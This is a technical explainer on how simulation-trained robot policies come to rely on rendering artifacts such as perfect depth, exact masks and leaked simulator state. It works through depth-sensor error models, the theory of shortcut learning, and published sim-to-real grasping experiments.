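# Robot policies that depend on the rendering artifacts of simulated cameras and depth sensors

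## What does a simulated camera get right that a real one gets wrong?

Many robots learn their skills in simulation before they handle real objects. A simulator is a program that models a robot and its surroundings, updates the model in small time steps, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. Engineers use it to train a policy, the learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions. A policy whose observations include images is called visuomotor. Simulation is cheap, thousands of copies of a scene can run at once, and failed attempts don't damage a real robot.

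A rendering artifact is any property of a simulated image that comes from how the program computed it and that the real sensor would not reproduce. Missing flaws count too, so a depth image without any noise has an artifact even if it looks better than a real one. When an artifact happens to predict the right action during training, the policy may learn to use it instead of the cue its designers intended, a shortcut that stops working on the real robot.

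### How a policy learns in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, the simulator scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. This usually takes far more attempts than a physical robot could make. In imitation learning, the policy learns from recorded demonstrations to output the action that the demonstrator took in the same situation. The demonstrator may be a person steering the robot or a planning program.

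A common recipe combines privileged state with rendered images. Privileged state is information that the simulator has and a real robot lacks, such as the exact position and orientation of every object. This short list of numbers needs no rendering and is much easier to learn from than a stream of images, so engineers first use it to train a teacher policy, often by reinforcement learning. They then train a student policy, which receives only sensor images and the robot's own joint readings, to imitate what the teacher would do. Only the student runs on the robot. Its training images still come from the renderer, so the recipe does not by itself remove artifacts.

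*Manipulation as in Simulation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of zero-shot transfer, in which a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot with no further training. The policy had learned from raw simulated depth, and it carried out two long manipulation tasks on real robots, with reflective and slender objects among those it handled. A learned model first cleaned up the real camera's depth images, which suggests that raw real and simulated depth differ considerably.

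### From a scene description to three images

The simulator starts with complete knowledge of the scene. Each object is a mesh of small triangles with a known position, orientation and material, and the lights and the camera have known positions too. The renderer must work out which surface each pixel sees. Most renderers use the pinhole model, in which light reaches the image through a single point. A surface point at (X, Y, Z), with Z measured along the viewing direction, lands on the image at

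x = f X / Z and y = f Y / Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels.

A rasterizer applies this to every triangle and finds the pixels that the triangle covers. Several triangles may cover the same pixel, so the rasterizer keeps a depth buffer, which stores the depth of the nearest surface found so far at each pixel. A new triangle replaces the old one at a pixel only if it is closer there. A ray tracer instead follows a line from the camera through each pixel and computes where that line first meets a surface.

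For the colour image, the simulator must then do a much harder calculation of how much light leaves that surface point towards the camera, given the lamps, the material, the shadows and the reflections from everything nearby. *Close the Optical Sensing Domain Gap by Physics-Grounded Active Stereo Sensor Simulation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that ray tracers are typically slower than rasterizers but handle indirect light far better. To run in real time, ray tracers follow few rays per pixel and then clean up the grainy image. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's robot-learning framework of that name, describes a renderer that path-traces a rough image, then denoises it and smooths its edges. It can also render at a lower resolution and upscale the image, which can introduce faults such as ghosting.

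Once the renderer has found the nearest surface, the distance to it is already in memory, so Zhang and colleagues call the clean depth map a by-product of rendering. To make a segmentation mask, an image that labels which pixels belong to which object, the renderer records the nearest surface's identity number instead of its colour. The simulator ManiSkill assigns each object this number automatically on loading, according to the documentation page ManiSkill's *Observation*. The program doesn't have to infer from colours which pixels show a cup, because it placed the cup in the scene. In *Isaac Lab*, the upscaler changes only the colour image and leaves depth and masks at their native resolution.

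Both outputs therefore match the simulator's own geometry exactly, apart from rounding (ManiSkill reports depth in whole millimetres) and the limited number of pixels. That geometry may not resemble a real kitchen.

Simulators can imitate real sensors, but often only if the user enables it. According to Isaac Lab's *Camera* documentation, the stage that models a camera's internal image processing is off by default. NVIDIA's *Depth Sensors* describes simulated stereo depth as an extra processing step that leaves the true distance image available. Stereolabs, which makes the ZED stereo cameras, warns in *Using the ZED in Isaac Lab* that the path meant for reinforcement and imitation learning provides the renderer's depth, not the depth a ZED would compute by stereo matching. Anyone who uses that path without changes will train on perfect depth, even if the scene includes an accurate model of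 the camera's body and lens.

### What a colour camera does to light

Light first passes through a lens. A wide-angle lens bends straight lines near the borders of the picture, and any lens leaves some distances out of focus. The sensor then collects light for a short time, so anything that moves blurs. Each sensor pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the camera measures one colour per pixel and interpolates the other two from the neighbours, which softens edges and lets colours bleed slightly. Random error in the light measurement adds noise. Finally, a processor adjusts brightness and white balance, and may also sharpen the picture or suppress noise.

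Stereolabs' *SDK-free depth capture in Isaac Sim* describes an optional model of the ZED's optics and processing in which automatic exposure takes about half a second to settle on a new scene, as it does on the real camera. Frames captured during that time can be too dark or too bright. A plain render has fixed exposure, perfect focus and no blur.

Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, tested which of these omissions matter by removing or changing one part of a simulated camera at a time. They measured the effect on two vision algorithms, one that finds traffic cones for a small autonomous car and one that segments city streets. With a single ray per pixel, each pixel takes its colour from only one object, so outlines are jagged, whereas their baseline of four rays gives softer edges. Such local details had far less effect than changes to the colour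 and content of the whole scene. Exposure and white balance are among the large effects because they change the whole image. Pixel noise was so faint in their real images, after processing and downsizing, that they left it out of the baseline simulation. A robot policy could be sensitive to different things than these vision algorithms, but the results are a reason not to assume that noise is the main difference between a render and a photograph.

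### How depth cameras measure distance

A passive stereo camera is a pair of ordinary cameras side by side, separated by a distance called the baseline. An object appears at a different position in each picture, and this shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects than for distant ones. For each small patch of the left picture, software searches the right picture for the best match and uses the disparity to compute the distance. The search needs visible detail. Zollhöfer (2019) points out in *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* that a wall of uniform colour gives no reliable match, because every patch resembles its neighbours. A repeating pattern gives several equally good matches, and the software may pick the wrong one.

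Active stereo adds an infrared projector that covers the scene with dots, so that even a blank wall has texture to match. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (Keselman, Woodfill and colleagues, 2017) describes how the R200, an early RealSense model, does the matching. Its processor compares patches at 64 candidate disparities, keeps the best one, and refines it to a fraction of a pixel. Any pixel that then fails one of a series of checks gets the value zero, meaning no measurement. At the resolution tested, the camera can't measure objects closer than about half a metre, because they shift by more than the 64 pixels it searches. Structured-light cameras such as the first Microsoft Kinect work similarly, but they replace one of the two cameras with the projector and look for a known pattern.

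A time-of-flight camera sends out light and measures how long it takes to return. Depth is the speed of light times the round-trip time, divided by two. One millimetre of depth corresponds to under seven trillionths of a second, and many consumer devices measure the phase shift of a modulated beam instead of timing a pulse directly. The method doesn't depend on surface texture, but it assumes that light reached each pixel by one direct path. At the edge of an object, a pixel can receive light from both the object and the background. The camera then reports a distance between the two, where there is no surface, and this false reading is called a flying pixel. Light that bounces off a mirror or a wall on the way arrives late and makes a surface seem too far away.

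The accounts by Zollhöfer, Keselman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, together with the geometry of each design, give roughly this picture of where each kind of camera fails:

| The camera faces | Passive stereo | Active stereo | Time-of-flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | Hole: nothing to match | Good reading from the dots | Good reading |
| An object's edge | Holes along the outline | Holes along the outline; narrow gaps close up | Flying pixels |
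| A black object | Noise or holes if little detail shows | Holes: the surface absorbs the dots | Holes: too little light returns |
| Shiny metal or a mirror | False depth from matching the reflection, or holes | Wrong or missing depth: the dots bounce away | False depth from indirect light, or holes |
| Glass | False depth from matching what lies behind, or holes | Wrong or missing depth: the dots pass through or bend | False depth from light on several paths, or holes |
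| Strong sunlight | Works | Dots fade; some models fall back on passive matching | Struggles |
| Greater distance | Error grows with the square of distance | The same, and the dots grow fainter | Weaker return and more noise, but no square law |

The R200's range also shrinks when difficult conditions combine. It could fill at least 95% of a white wall with readings out to about 6 m, but for a dark floor, tilted away from the camera and low in the picture, Keselman and colleagues calculated a range of about 1.4 m, which matched what they measured. A walking robot has much the same view of the ground ahead. The R200 also wrongly closed gaps narrower than five pixels, about 1% of the distance, so a one-centimetre slot could disappear at one metre.

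### Why stereo error grows with the square of distance

The pinhole equations are enough to derive the rule. Put the left camera at the origin and the right camera a baseline B to its right. A point at sideways position X and depth z appears at f X / z in the left picture and at f (X − B) / z in the right one. The disparity d is the difference:

d = f B / z, and therefore z = f B / d.

To see what a small matching error does, differentiate z with respect to d. The result is −f B / d². Substituting d = f B / z turns this into −z² / (f B). Leaving the sign aside,

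depth error = z² × disparity error / (f × B).

A stereo camera's depth error grows with the square of distance. Intel's *BKM For Tuning D435 and D415 Cameras Webinar* lists a baseline of 50 mm for the RealSense D435, and Intel's *BKMs Tuning RealSense D4xx Cam* gives 0.1 pixel as the upper limit on disparity error for a well-calibrated camera facing a textured wall. With an assumed focal length of 640 pixels and a disparity error of 0.1 pixel, the depth error at 1 m is 1,000² × 0.1 / (640 × 50), or about 3 mm. It is 12.5 mm at 2 m and only about 0.3 mm at 30 cm. An object shifts by 32 pixels at 1 m but only 16 at 2 m, so the same 0.1-pixel error covers a much larger range of depths when the object is far away.

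Measured depth noise grows roughly with the square of distance, as the formula predicts. Keselman and colleagues pointed an R200, which has a 70 mm baseline, at a white wall and found noise of 2.1 mm at 1 m and 8.0 mm at 2 m. Doubling the distance multiplied the error by 3.8, where the formula predicts 4. The formula assumes a constant disparity error, which fails for an active camera at long range, when its projected dots become too faint.

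Some of the error is systematic. *Why Having 10,000 Parameters in Your Camera Model is Better Than Twelve* (2019) gives the example of a 0.05-pixel calibration error in a D435-type camera, which shifts depth by about 0.6 cm at 2 m. This shift stays the same from frame to frame, so averaging frames does not remove it, and adding random noise to simulated depth does not reproduce it.

Confusing depth with range can do more damage than any of this. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) distinguishes depth, the distance measured perpendicular to the image plane, from range, the straight-line distance to the point. Isaac Lab can output both. Thirty degrees from the centre of the image, range exceeds depth by 15%, so flat walls will appear curved to a policy that trained on one and receives the other. On the robot, this programming error could easily be mistaken for a sensor problem.

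### Noise and holes

The formula covers only pixels for which the camera found a match. Depth noise is error in the distances a sensor reports, and a hole is a pixel or region for which it reports no distance. Liu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "value noise", in which they include constant bias and blur, and "hole noise". A camera with little noise can still leave many holes. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) reports noise of 0.19 mm and holes in 16.4% of the image for one wrist-mounted camera.

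The camera's software can reduce false depth readings, but it then leaves more pixels with no reading. Keselman and colleagues tested the R200 on a scene closer than its minimum distance, where any reading had to be false. The camera returned depth for 91.3% of pixels with the checks off and 0.5% with the strictest setting. The strict setting also reduced the maximum distance at which the camera returned depth for 95% of a white wall, from 7.0 m to 4.2 m. A robot's depth images may therefore have many errors or many gaps, depending on a setting that papers do not always report.

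Real and simulated cameras can also use the same depth value to mean different things. The R200 writes zero when it rejects a match, which could happen on a black mug well within reach. ManiSkill writes zero for a pixel beyond the camera's far limit. A policy trained with zeros only in empty background may therefore treat a hole in a nearby object as free space. One answer is a validity mask, an extra image channel that marks which depth pixels are measurements and which are holes.

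Holes in a real depth image also cluster at edges, where a gripper has to close. NVIDIA's *Depth Camera Randomization*, a page of course material, compares a simulated image with one from a RealSense camera and points to these holes, which appear where stereo matching fails, and to noise that varies across the image.

### Five kinds of rendering artifact

The differences that can mislead a policy fall into five groups, though a single image may contain several of them.

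- Perfect depth: every surface in range has a correct distance, including black plastic and the rims of objects, and glass too when the renderer treats it as an ordinary surface.
- Perfect masks: each object's outline is right to the pixel in every frame. A real robot has to obtain its masks from a segmentation model, which can miss an object or merge two.
- Textures and lighting: simulated surfaces are often uniform or covered with a repeating pattern, under a few tidy lamps, and each renderer has its own way of shading them.
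- Sampling patterns: a renderer samples the scene at a limited number of points. Where the scene has finer detail than the samples can capture, aliasing appears, meaning false patterns such as broken lines and stair-stepped edges. Renderers that reuse earlier frames can add ghosting, faint traces of where things were a moment ago.
- Leaked state: privileged state reaches the policy by accident. It may be visible in the image, as when the simulator draws a marker at the goal, or it may travel beside it. ManiSkill lets users combine images and privileged state in a single setting, and its camera observations also carry a field for task-specific information such as the goal position. Anything that a task's programmer puts in that field reaches the policy along with the pictures, whether or not a real robot could know it.

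## Why would a policy come to depend on a simulator's images?

Training adjusts a policy to use whatever in its images predicts the right action, whether or not a real camera would produce the same cue.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

Suppose an observation contains an intended feature u, which determines the right action a, and an incidental feature v, which does not. For a robot picking up a cup, u would be the cup's shape and position, and v might be the texture of the table. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write the condition for a sound policy as

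P(a | u, v) = P(a | u).

For a given u, in other words, changing v should not change how likely the policy is to choose each action.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that a policy can learn to violate this condition when u and v are correlated in the training data. If the cup is on the left whenever the table is wooden and on the right whenever it is white, the table predicts where to reach. A policy that looks only at the table then fits the training data as well as one that looks at the cup. New test images from the same source won't show which one the policy uses. The test has to break the correlation, for instance by putting the cup on the left of the white table.

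Perfect depth fits this definition a little awkwardly. The table's texture has no real connection to the cup's position, but simulated depth is a true measurement of it, and a real camera also measures depth, though less accurately. Only the accuracy is incidental, so a policy is right to use depth but gives it too much weight.

### A toy example: depth that is too accurate

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. A policy must estimate an object's position along a line. A colour cue gives the position with a typical error of 2 mm, and simulated depth gives it with an error of 0.1 mm. The two errors are independent and average out to zero. The policy puts weight w on depth and 1 − w on colour, so its mean squared error is

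w² × 0.1² + (1 − w)² × 2².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the least-squares weight:

w = 2² / (2² + 0.1²) = 4 / 4.01 = 0.9975.

In simulation, the best possible solution puts 99.75% of the weight on depth and has an error of about 0.1 mm.

Now suppose the real camera's depth error is 5 mm. The weights stay as they were, and the error becomes

√(0.9975² × 5² + 0.0025² × 2²) = 4.99 mm.

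Colour alone would have given an error of 2 mm, so the depth camera has made the robot about two and a half times less accurate. If the policy had trained with the real 5 mm depth error, the same formula would have put 13.8% of the weight on depth. The error would then have been 1.86 mm, slightly better than colour alone, so even poor depth readings help when the policy weights them by their real accuracy.

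With these weights, depth does harm only when its real error exceeds about 2 mm. The stereo camera in the earlier calculation reaches an error of 5 mm only at about 1.3 m, so a wrist camera close to its object might do no harm.

It also matters whether the error averages out. Independent errors largely cancel across the thousands of depth pixels a network receives. In simulation, Rasool and colleagues took policies trained on perfect depth and added about 4.5 mm of independent noise at deployment. Average success changed by at most about one percentage point. The error in the toy example is closer to a calibration error, which shifts neighbouring pixels together.

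### Cues that are easier to learn

Least squares weights the two cues strictly by their accuracy, but neural networks can rely on a cue more than its accuracy justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated artificial classification data with two hidden features. The intended feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was less reliable, but they made it more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. They then compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data.

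When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times stronger in the input, the networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and this excess generally grew with depth. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. Hermann and colleagues also tested images in which the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the colour of the larger shape even when the colour of the smaller one was more predictive.

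Size matters for rendered images because floors, walls and lighting cover many more pixels than the handle of a cup. Depth may also be highly available, because each depth pixel already records a distance that a network would otherwise have to infer from apparent size and shading. Neither point comes from a test on robot policies, but both suggest that the toy example understates the problem.

Part of the explanation is that networks learn some features faster than others. In a standard approximation for very wide networks, the training error splits into components that shrink independently. Component i shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λᵢ measures how strongly the network responds to that component. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks on data that fall into clusters.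 Features shared by the largest clusters had the largest λ, so the network learned them first.

Those features also keep more influence once training has finished. In the simplest case that Lim and colleagues treat, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's feature has size

π m / (σ² + π m²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² the average spread within clusters. Take m = 1 and σ² = 0.5. A cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.66 and one with 5% gets 0.09. If the spread is almost zero, both weights are close to 1 and the imbalance hardly matters. Real images vary a great deal within each group, so the imbalance does matter.

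This is compatible with the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because the two papers measure different things. Hermann and colleagues measure how much more a model relies on a feature than the best classifier does, while Lim and colleagues show that the best fit to unbalanced data already favours the majority. Simulated data are an extreme case of imbalance. If the simulator always provides exact depth, there is no minority of frames with wrong depth, so training never penalises the policy for relying on depth.

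### Imitation and reinforcement learning

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) points out that imitation learning does not directly maximize a policy's success. The implications for rendering artifacts are inferred from this, not shown by experiment.

Imitation learning counts any difference from the demonstrator's action as an error, even if it doesn't affect the task. If a gripper has a centimetre to spare on each side of a cup, the grasp succeeds with an error of either 2 mm or 0.1 mm. But the squared error is 400 times larger at 2 mm, so training still pushes the policy to estimate depth more exactly. Imitation also copies accidental patterns in the demonstrations. If the demonstrator is a teacher with privileged state, the student has to reproduce actions whose reasons may not be visible in its images. Any artifact that reveals the hidden state will reduce the student's error.

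In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends on the outcome of the policy's actions. If depth accurate to 2 mm is enough to grasp a cup, the policy gains little reward from exact depth, although it would gain more when inserting a plug with a fraction of a millimetre to spare. The policy also tries its own actions, which tends to break patterns that come only from a demonstrator's habits. Reinforcement learning therefore offers some protection against shortcuts that come from how people collected the data, but much less against those that come from rendering, because every attempt uses the same renderer.

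### A robot that followed the background

Agia and colleagues produced a shortcut deliberately on a real robot arm. The task was to take a particular book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, the arm could pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, the arm had to pull vertically so that the upper book would not fall. The training set contained 120 demonstrations, 60 of each motion, but the background was not balanced:

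| Situation | Correct motion | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target book alone | Horizontal | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top | Vertical | 20 | 40 |

Here u is whether a book lies on top, and v is the background colour. Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull.

The policy, which saw only colour images, succeeded in 44% of 25 trials in front of the white background. It often pulled horizontally despite the book on top, making the book fall. Agia and colleagues used the outcomes of such trials to estimate how much each demonstration helped or harmed the policy's success. They then removed the worst-scoring half of the demonstrations, many of which were horizontal pulls against white. A policy trained on the remaining, better balanced half succeeded in 84% of trials.

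With 25 trials each, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 27–63% and 65–94%, but they do not overlap. The robot, the camera and the test scenes were the same, so the improvement must have come from the training data. But all the tests used the white background. Testing the policy on the same books against both colours would have been the most direct test of whether the background drove the choice.

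Because no simulator was involved, the result shows that a shortcut can cause more than half of all attempts to fail even when the training and test images come from the same kind of camera.

### Shortcuts in fragmented datasets

Xing and colleagues found the same problem in generalist policies, which learn many tasks from large pooled datasets and usually take a written instruction and camera images as input. In a simulated test, three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel but consistently went to pick up a Coke can. The policies had trained on both tasks, but the tasks came from different parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 tasks in the part of the collection they studied, and only 165 overlapped between sub-datasets. Each laboratory also had its own rooms and camera positions,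 so the look of a scene can reveal which tasks are likely.

They put a number on this for two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks. Within each one, viewpoint and task are independent. Seeing the viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an image belongs to, and this is exactly one bit of information about the task. As a share of the total variety in viewpoints and tasks, the correlation is

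4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of viewpoint and task within each sub-dataset, in bits. If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the correlation is complete. With four equally common viewpoints and four tasks in each, C is 8 and the value falls to one third. The one bit is still there, but it now settles a smaller part of what the policy has to work out.

Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound that falls to zero once both sub-datasets cover the same viewpoints and tasks. The bound seems too optimistic, because the proportions also matter. If one viewpoint and one task each make up 99% of the first sub-dataset and 1% of the second, that viewpoint still predicts that task. In the bookshelf data, the white background appeared with both motions, and the policy still learned to follow it.

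To test the idea, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves a bowl to a plate. One sub-dataset paired certain bowl positions with one range of camera viewpoints, and the other paired different positions with a different range. They tested three policies with these pairings swapped: Diffusion Policy, which takes only images as input, and MiniVLA and π0, which also take instructions. The policies could fail every swapped test when the viewpoints within each sub-dataset varied little or the two ranges were far apart. With more varied viewpoints or a smaller gap, all three succeeded in some tests.

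Variety didn't always help. More bowl positions made no difference to Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it received no instruction specifying the task. Increasing the viewpoints from two to ten, with a separate one for each task, reduced MiniVLA's success on the swapped tests to zero, because each viewpoint became a shortcut for identifying its task.

In the real-robot version, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained π0 on two tasks, using 20 demonstrations and a different camera for each task. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. Raters gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera in training, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear.

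| Training data | Mean shortcut score | Success on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object connects the two viewpoints because its task occurs with both. It also adds demonstrations to a very small training set. The extra demonstrations alone might raise success somewhat, but they would not so easily explain why the shortcut disappeared.

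A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but whether a policy takes it depends partly on the network and its earlier training. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO viewpoint test with seven models at three distances between the viewpoints. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, took no shortcuts. When they replaced its pretrained vision-and-language component with PaliGemma, which π0 uses, it became the most shortcut-prone of the SmolVLA variants.

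### Three explanations for failure on a real robot

When a policy does well in simulation and badly on a robot, that difference alone does not show that it depended on a cue that exists only in simulation. The robot's images may lie outside the range the policy trained on, or the real sensor may not capture the information that the task requires.

The toy example shows how dependence and missing information can combine. The error was 0.1 mm in simulation and 4.99 mm on the robot, while the best possible weights for the real sensors would have given 1.86 mm. The rise from 0.1 to 1.86 mm comes from lost information, which training can't recover from those sensors, and the rest comes from depending on accuracy that only the simulator provided.

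Unfamiliar input is a separate problem from shortcuts. If a renderer shades every training image the same way, the shading cannot predict which action is right, so it is not a shortcut by the formal definition. The policy may still fail when the shading changes, because training never determined how it should respond. A hole in a depth image can combine unfamiliar input with dependence. For example, if the camera writes zero for an object 500 mm away, the toy policy places the object about 1 mm from the lens.

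Different observations would support each explanation:

| Explanation | What to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a cue that exists only in simulation | In simulation, replace only that cue with the same cue from another scene | The policy acts on the false cue, for example by reaching for where the other scene's object was |
| Input outside the training range | Change the image's appearance without removing or contradicting anything the task needs | Performance falls anyway, and recovers after training on such images |
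| Information the sensor never captured | Train a new policy on the real sensor's images, or on a close imitation of them | The new policy also fails, but succeeds with a better or additional sensor |

Deleting a cue is a less informative test, because the policy is not used to seeing input without it. When Rasool and colleagues replaced the depth image with a uniform blank, success fell by 40 percentage points for policies built on ResNet-18. It fell by only 8 points when they gave the same policies depth from another scene. They estimate that about three quarters of the effect of blanking may come from unfamiliar input. Policies with pretrained image networks still lost 30 to 33 points when the depth came from another scene, so they did depend on depth. Unfamiliar input may also help explain why some policies trained on clean depth do worse than policies that use colour alone once holes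 appear in the depth image.

Wrong contact forces or friction in the simulator can also make a policy fail on the robot. Degrading the images inside the simulator leaves the physics unchanged, so any drop in performance there must come from the images.

Most transfer studies seem to report little more than success rates in simulation and on the robot, and all three explanations fit those two numbers. A remedy that works doesn't necessarily identify the cause either. For example, adding noise to simulated depth makes a policy depend less on exact distances, but it also widens the range of images the policy is trained on.

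## What happens when a policy trained on perfect depth meets a real depth camera?

A policy trained on perfect depth can fail on every attempt with a real depth camera. The clearest cases come from robot arms whose policies take only depth as input, which rules out the renderer's colours and lighting as the cause. In two such experiments, policies that did well in simulation never completed the task on the real arm. Changing only the depth images recovered most of the lost performance, in some comparisons with the same trained network, so wrong friction or contact forces in the simulator can't explain these failures.

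### From 91% in simulation to zero

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuDepGrasp*, trained a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper to pick up single objects from a table. A teacher policy with access to privileged state learned the task by reinforcement learning, then produced about 1,200 successful demonstrations in simulation. A student policy learned to imitate these demonstrations, taking the three latest depth images and the arm's joint readings as input and choosing a new action ten times a second. On the real arm, a fixed RealSense D455, a stereo camera from the same family as the D435, supplied the depth images.

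They tested several versions on six kinds of object seen in training, such as apples, bananas and cubes, and on six new kinds. A grasp counted as a success if the arm lifted the object to 40 cm without dropping it.

| Depth in training | Depth on the robot | Success in simulation, familiar objects | Real success, all 12 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Raw | 91.3% | 0% |
| Exact plus random noise | Raw | 85.6% | 0% |
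| Exact | Raw, with holes filled | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| Estimated from simulated colour | Estimated from real colour | 83.8% | 78.7% |
| Learned noise, without grafting | Raw | Not reported | 58.0% |
| Learned noise, with grafting | Raw | Not reported | 95.7% |

Zhou and colleagues report 20 real-world trials per object. A few of their percentages, such as 17.5% and 35.7%, can't come from exactly 20 trials, so the number must have varied. The differences in success rate are large enough that this variation hardly matters.

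The same network that scored zero succeeded 46.5% of the time when a standard image-processing routine replaced missing pixels with values estimated from their surroundings. Nothing else changed, including the other distances, so the missing pixels must have caused a large part of the failure. Success ranged from 17.5% for apples to 90% for bananas. The routine does not identify what belongs in a hole, so it can easily blend the edge of an object into the table.

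The 95.7% result shows that the camera's raw images contained enough information to grasp the objects. The policy trained on exact depth received raw images from the same camera, so its 0% result was due to what it had learned. It may have relied on complete depth, or it may never have learned to handle holes in the depth image. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Zhou and colleagues did not test the policy on complete but false depth.

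The student's success rate on familiar objects was 97.5% on the real arm, higher than the privileged teacher's 95.4% in simulation. The simulated tests used a wider and harder range of starting positions, so this difference doesn't show that the student is better than its teacher. It is safer to compare the real results with each other.

In the version that estimates depth from colour, a network called Depth Anything V2 replaces the depth sensor, both in simulation and on the robot. It estimates depth from a single colour image. Its estimates are less exact than the simulator's depth, which lowers the policy's score by about 7 points in simulation. But the errors are similar in simulation and on the real arm, where the policy lost only about 5 more points. However, the estimates depend on the simulated colour images, so textures and lighting matter again.

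Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely each policy's training images resembled the images it received on the robot. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of the features that an image network extracts and is lower for more similar sets of images. The distance was 422 for exact depth, 109 for depth from colour and 87 for learned noise. Random noise and hole filling both scored 242, but one gave 0% real success and the other 46.5%, so a similarity score like this is a poor substitute for a test on the robot.

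### Learning where the camera leaves holes

The best version of the policy was trained on simulated depth images that a generator had degraded. The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. To train it, Zhou and colleagues used a D455 camera to record 80 sequences of colour and depth images while a robot handled six objects. They didn't have to measure the true distances or match the recordings with simulated copies.

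For each recording, an existing network estimated a smooth depth image c from the colour video. This image has no holes and shows the layout of the scene, but not distances in metres. The training procedure then took the real depth image d₀, mixed it with random noise ε to get a noisier image dₖ, and asked the diffusion model to predict that noise. The loss was the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(dₖ, c, k)‖²,

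where ε_θ is the model's prediction and k the noise level. To use the trained generator, one starts with pure noise, supplies a smooth depth image c of a simulated scene, and removes the predicted noise step by step. The result is a depth image with holes roughly where a D455 would leave them, for example along the edges of objects and of the gripper.

The holes look right, but the distances around them are less reliable. The generator has to produce a value for every pixel, and c contains no absolute scale. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the artifacts and copy them onto the simulator's depth, a step they call grafting. A threshold picks out the pixels that look like artifacts, such as holes. The mask M is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the final image is

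d_final = d_sim × (1 − M) + d_pred × M.

Suppose an apple is 700 mm from the camera. At one pixel on its rim, the generator outputs 0, which is a hole, so M is 1 and the final image has a hole there. At the next pixel, the generator outputs 684 mm, which isn't an artifact, so M is 0 and the final image keeps the correct 700 mm.

Without grafting, the second pixel would read 684 mm, and the real-world success rate fell from 95.7% to 58.0% when the policy trained on such images. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of accurate distances. A likely mechanism is that the teacher's recorded movement is still correct for an apple at 700 mm, so the student learns to pair the right movement with the wrong distance. On the real arm, the camera reports a distance close to 700 mm, and the gripper would then go to the wrong place.

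Grafting also means that the most successful policy trained on perfect depth at every pixel outside the mask. It could depend on exact distances as much as the failed policy did, and it still worked. At this range, the few millimetres of error from a stereo camera seem to have done little harm to a two-finger gripper. That fits the toy calculation, in which training on exact depth hurts only when the real error is large enough, and it makes missing depth the most likely cause of the failure. Rasool and colleagues test noise and holes separately.

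The objects were mostly fruit, blocks and bread, which are fairly easy for a depth camera. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their generator mainly reproduces holes caused by an object's material and doesn't yet cover the distorted distances at the borders of transparent objects. The weakest result was 65% for lemons, which they attribute to the lemon's smooth surface and its tendency to roll away.

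### Simulating the camera's optics

An older approach copies the process inside the camera, so that errors arise for the same reasons as in reality. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2022 for the RealSense D415, an active stereo camera. Their simulation has four steps:

1. Match each object's simulated material to real pictures in colour and infrared. The robot takes the pictures in about two minutes, and the search for the best roughness, metallic shine and transparency takes up to an hour per object.
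2. Project the D415's own dot pattern into the scene and trace the infrared light to both simulated cameras.
3. Add sensor noise, with settings estimated from 33 sets of 100 real frames.
4. Run a stereo-matching program on the two infrared images, including the usual checks that reject doubtful matches.

If the dots pass through a glass bottle, the matching fails and leaves a hole in the depth image, so nobody has to specify where the holes go. The matching program processes more than 200 image pairs a second on a graphics card, which is fast enough for training.

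Zhang and colleagues tested their depth camera simulation by training grasping policies with the teacher-and-student method and running them on a robot with a D415 on its wrist. Each policy made ten small movements, then the gripper went down, closed and lifted. They tried each policy ten times on each of eight objects, six of them real household objects chosen to be difficult for a depth camera. The policy trained on the renderer's clean depth succeeded in 49 of 80 attempts. The policy trained with DepthSynth, an earlier simulator that also matches stereo images but can't reproduce shiny and transparent surfaces properly, succeeded in 55. The policy trained with the full simulation succeeded in 77.

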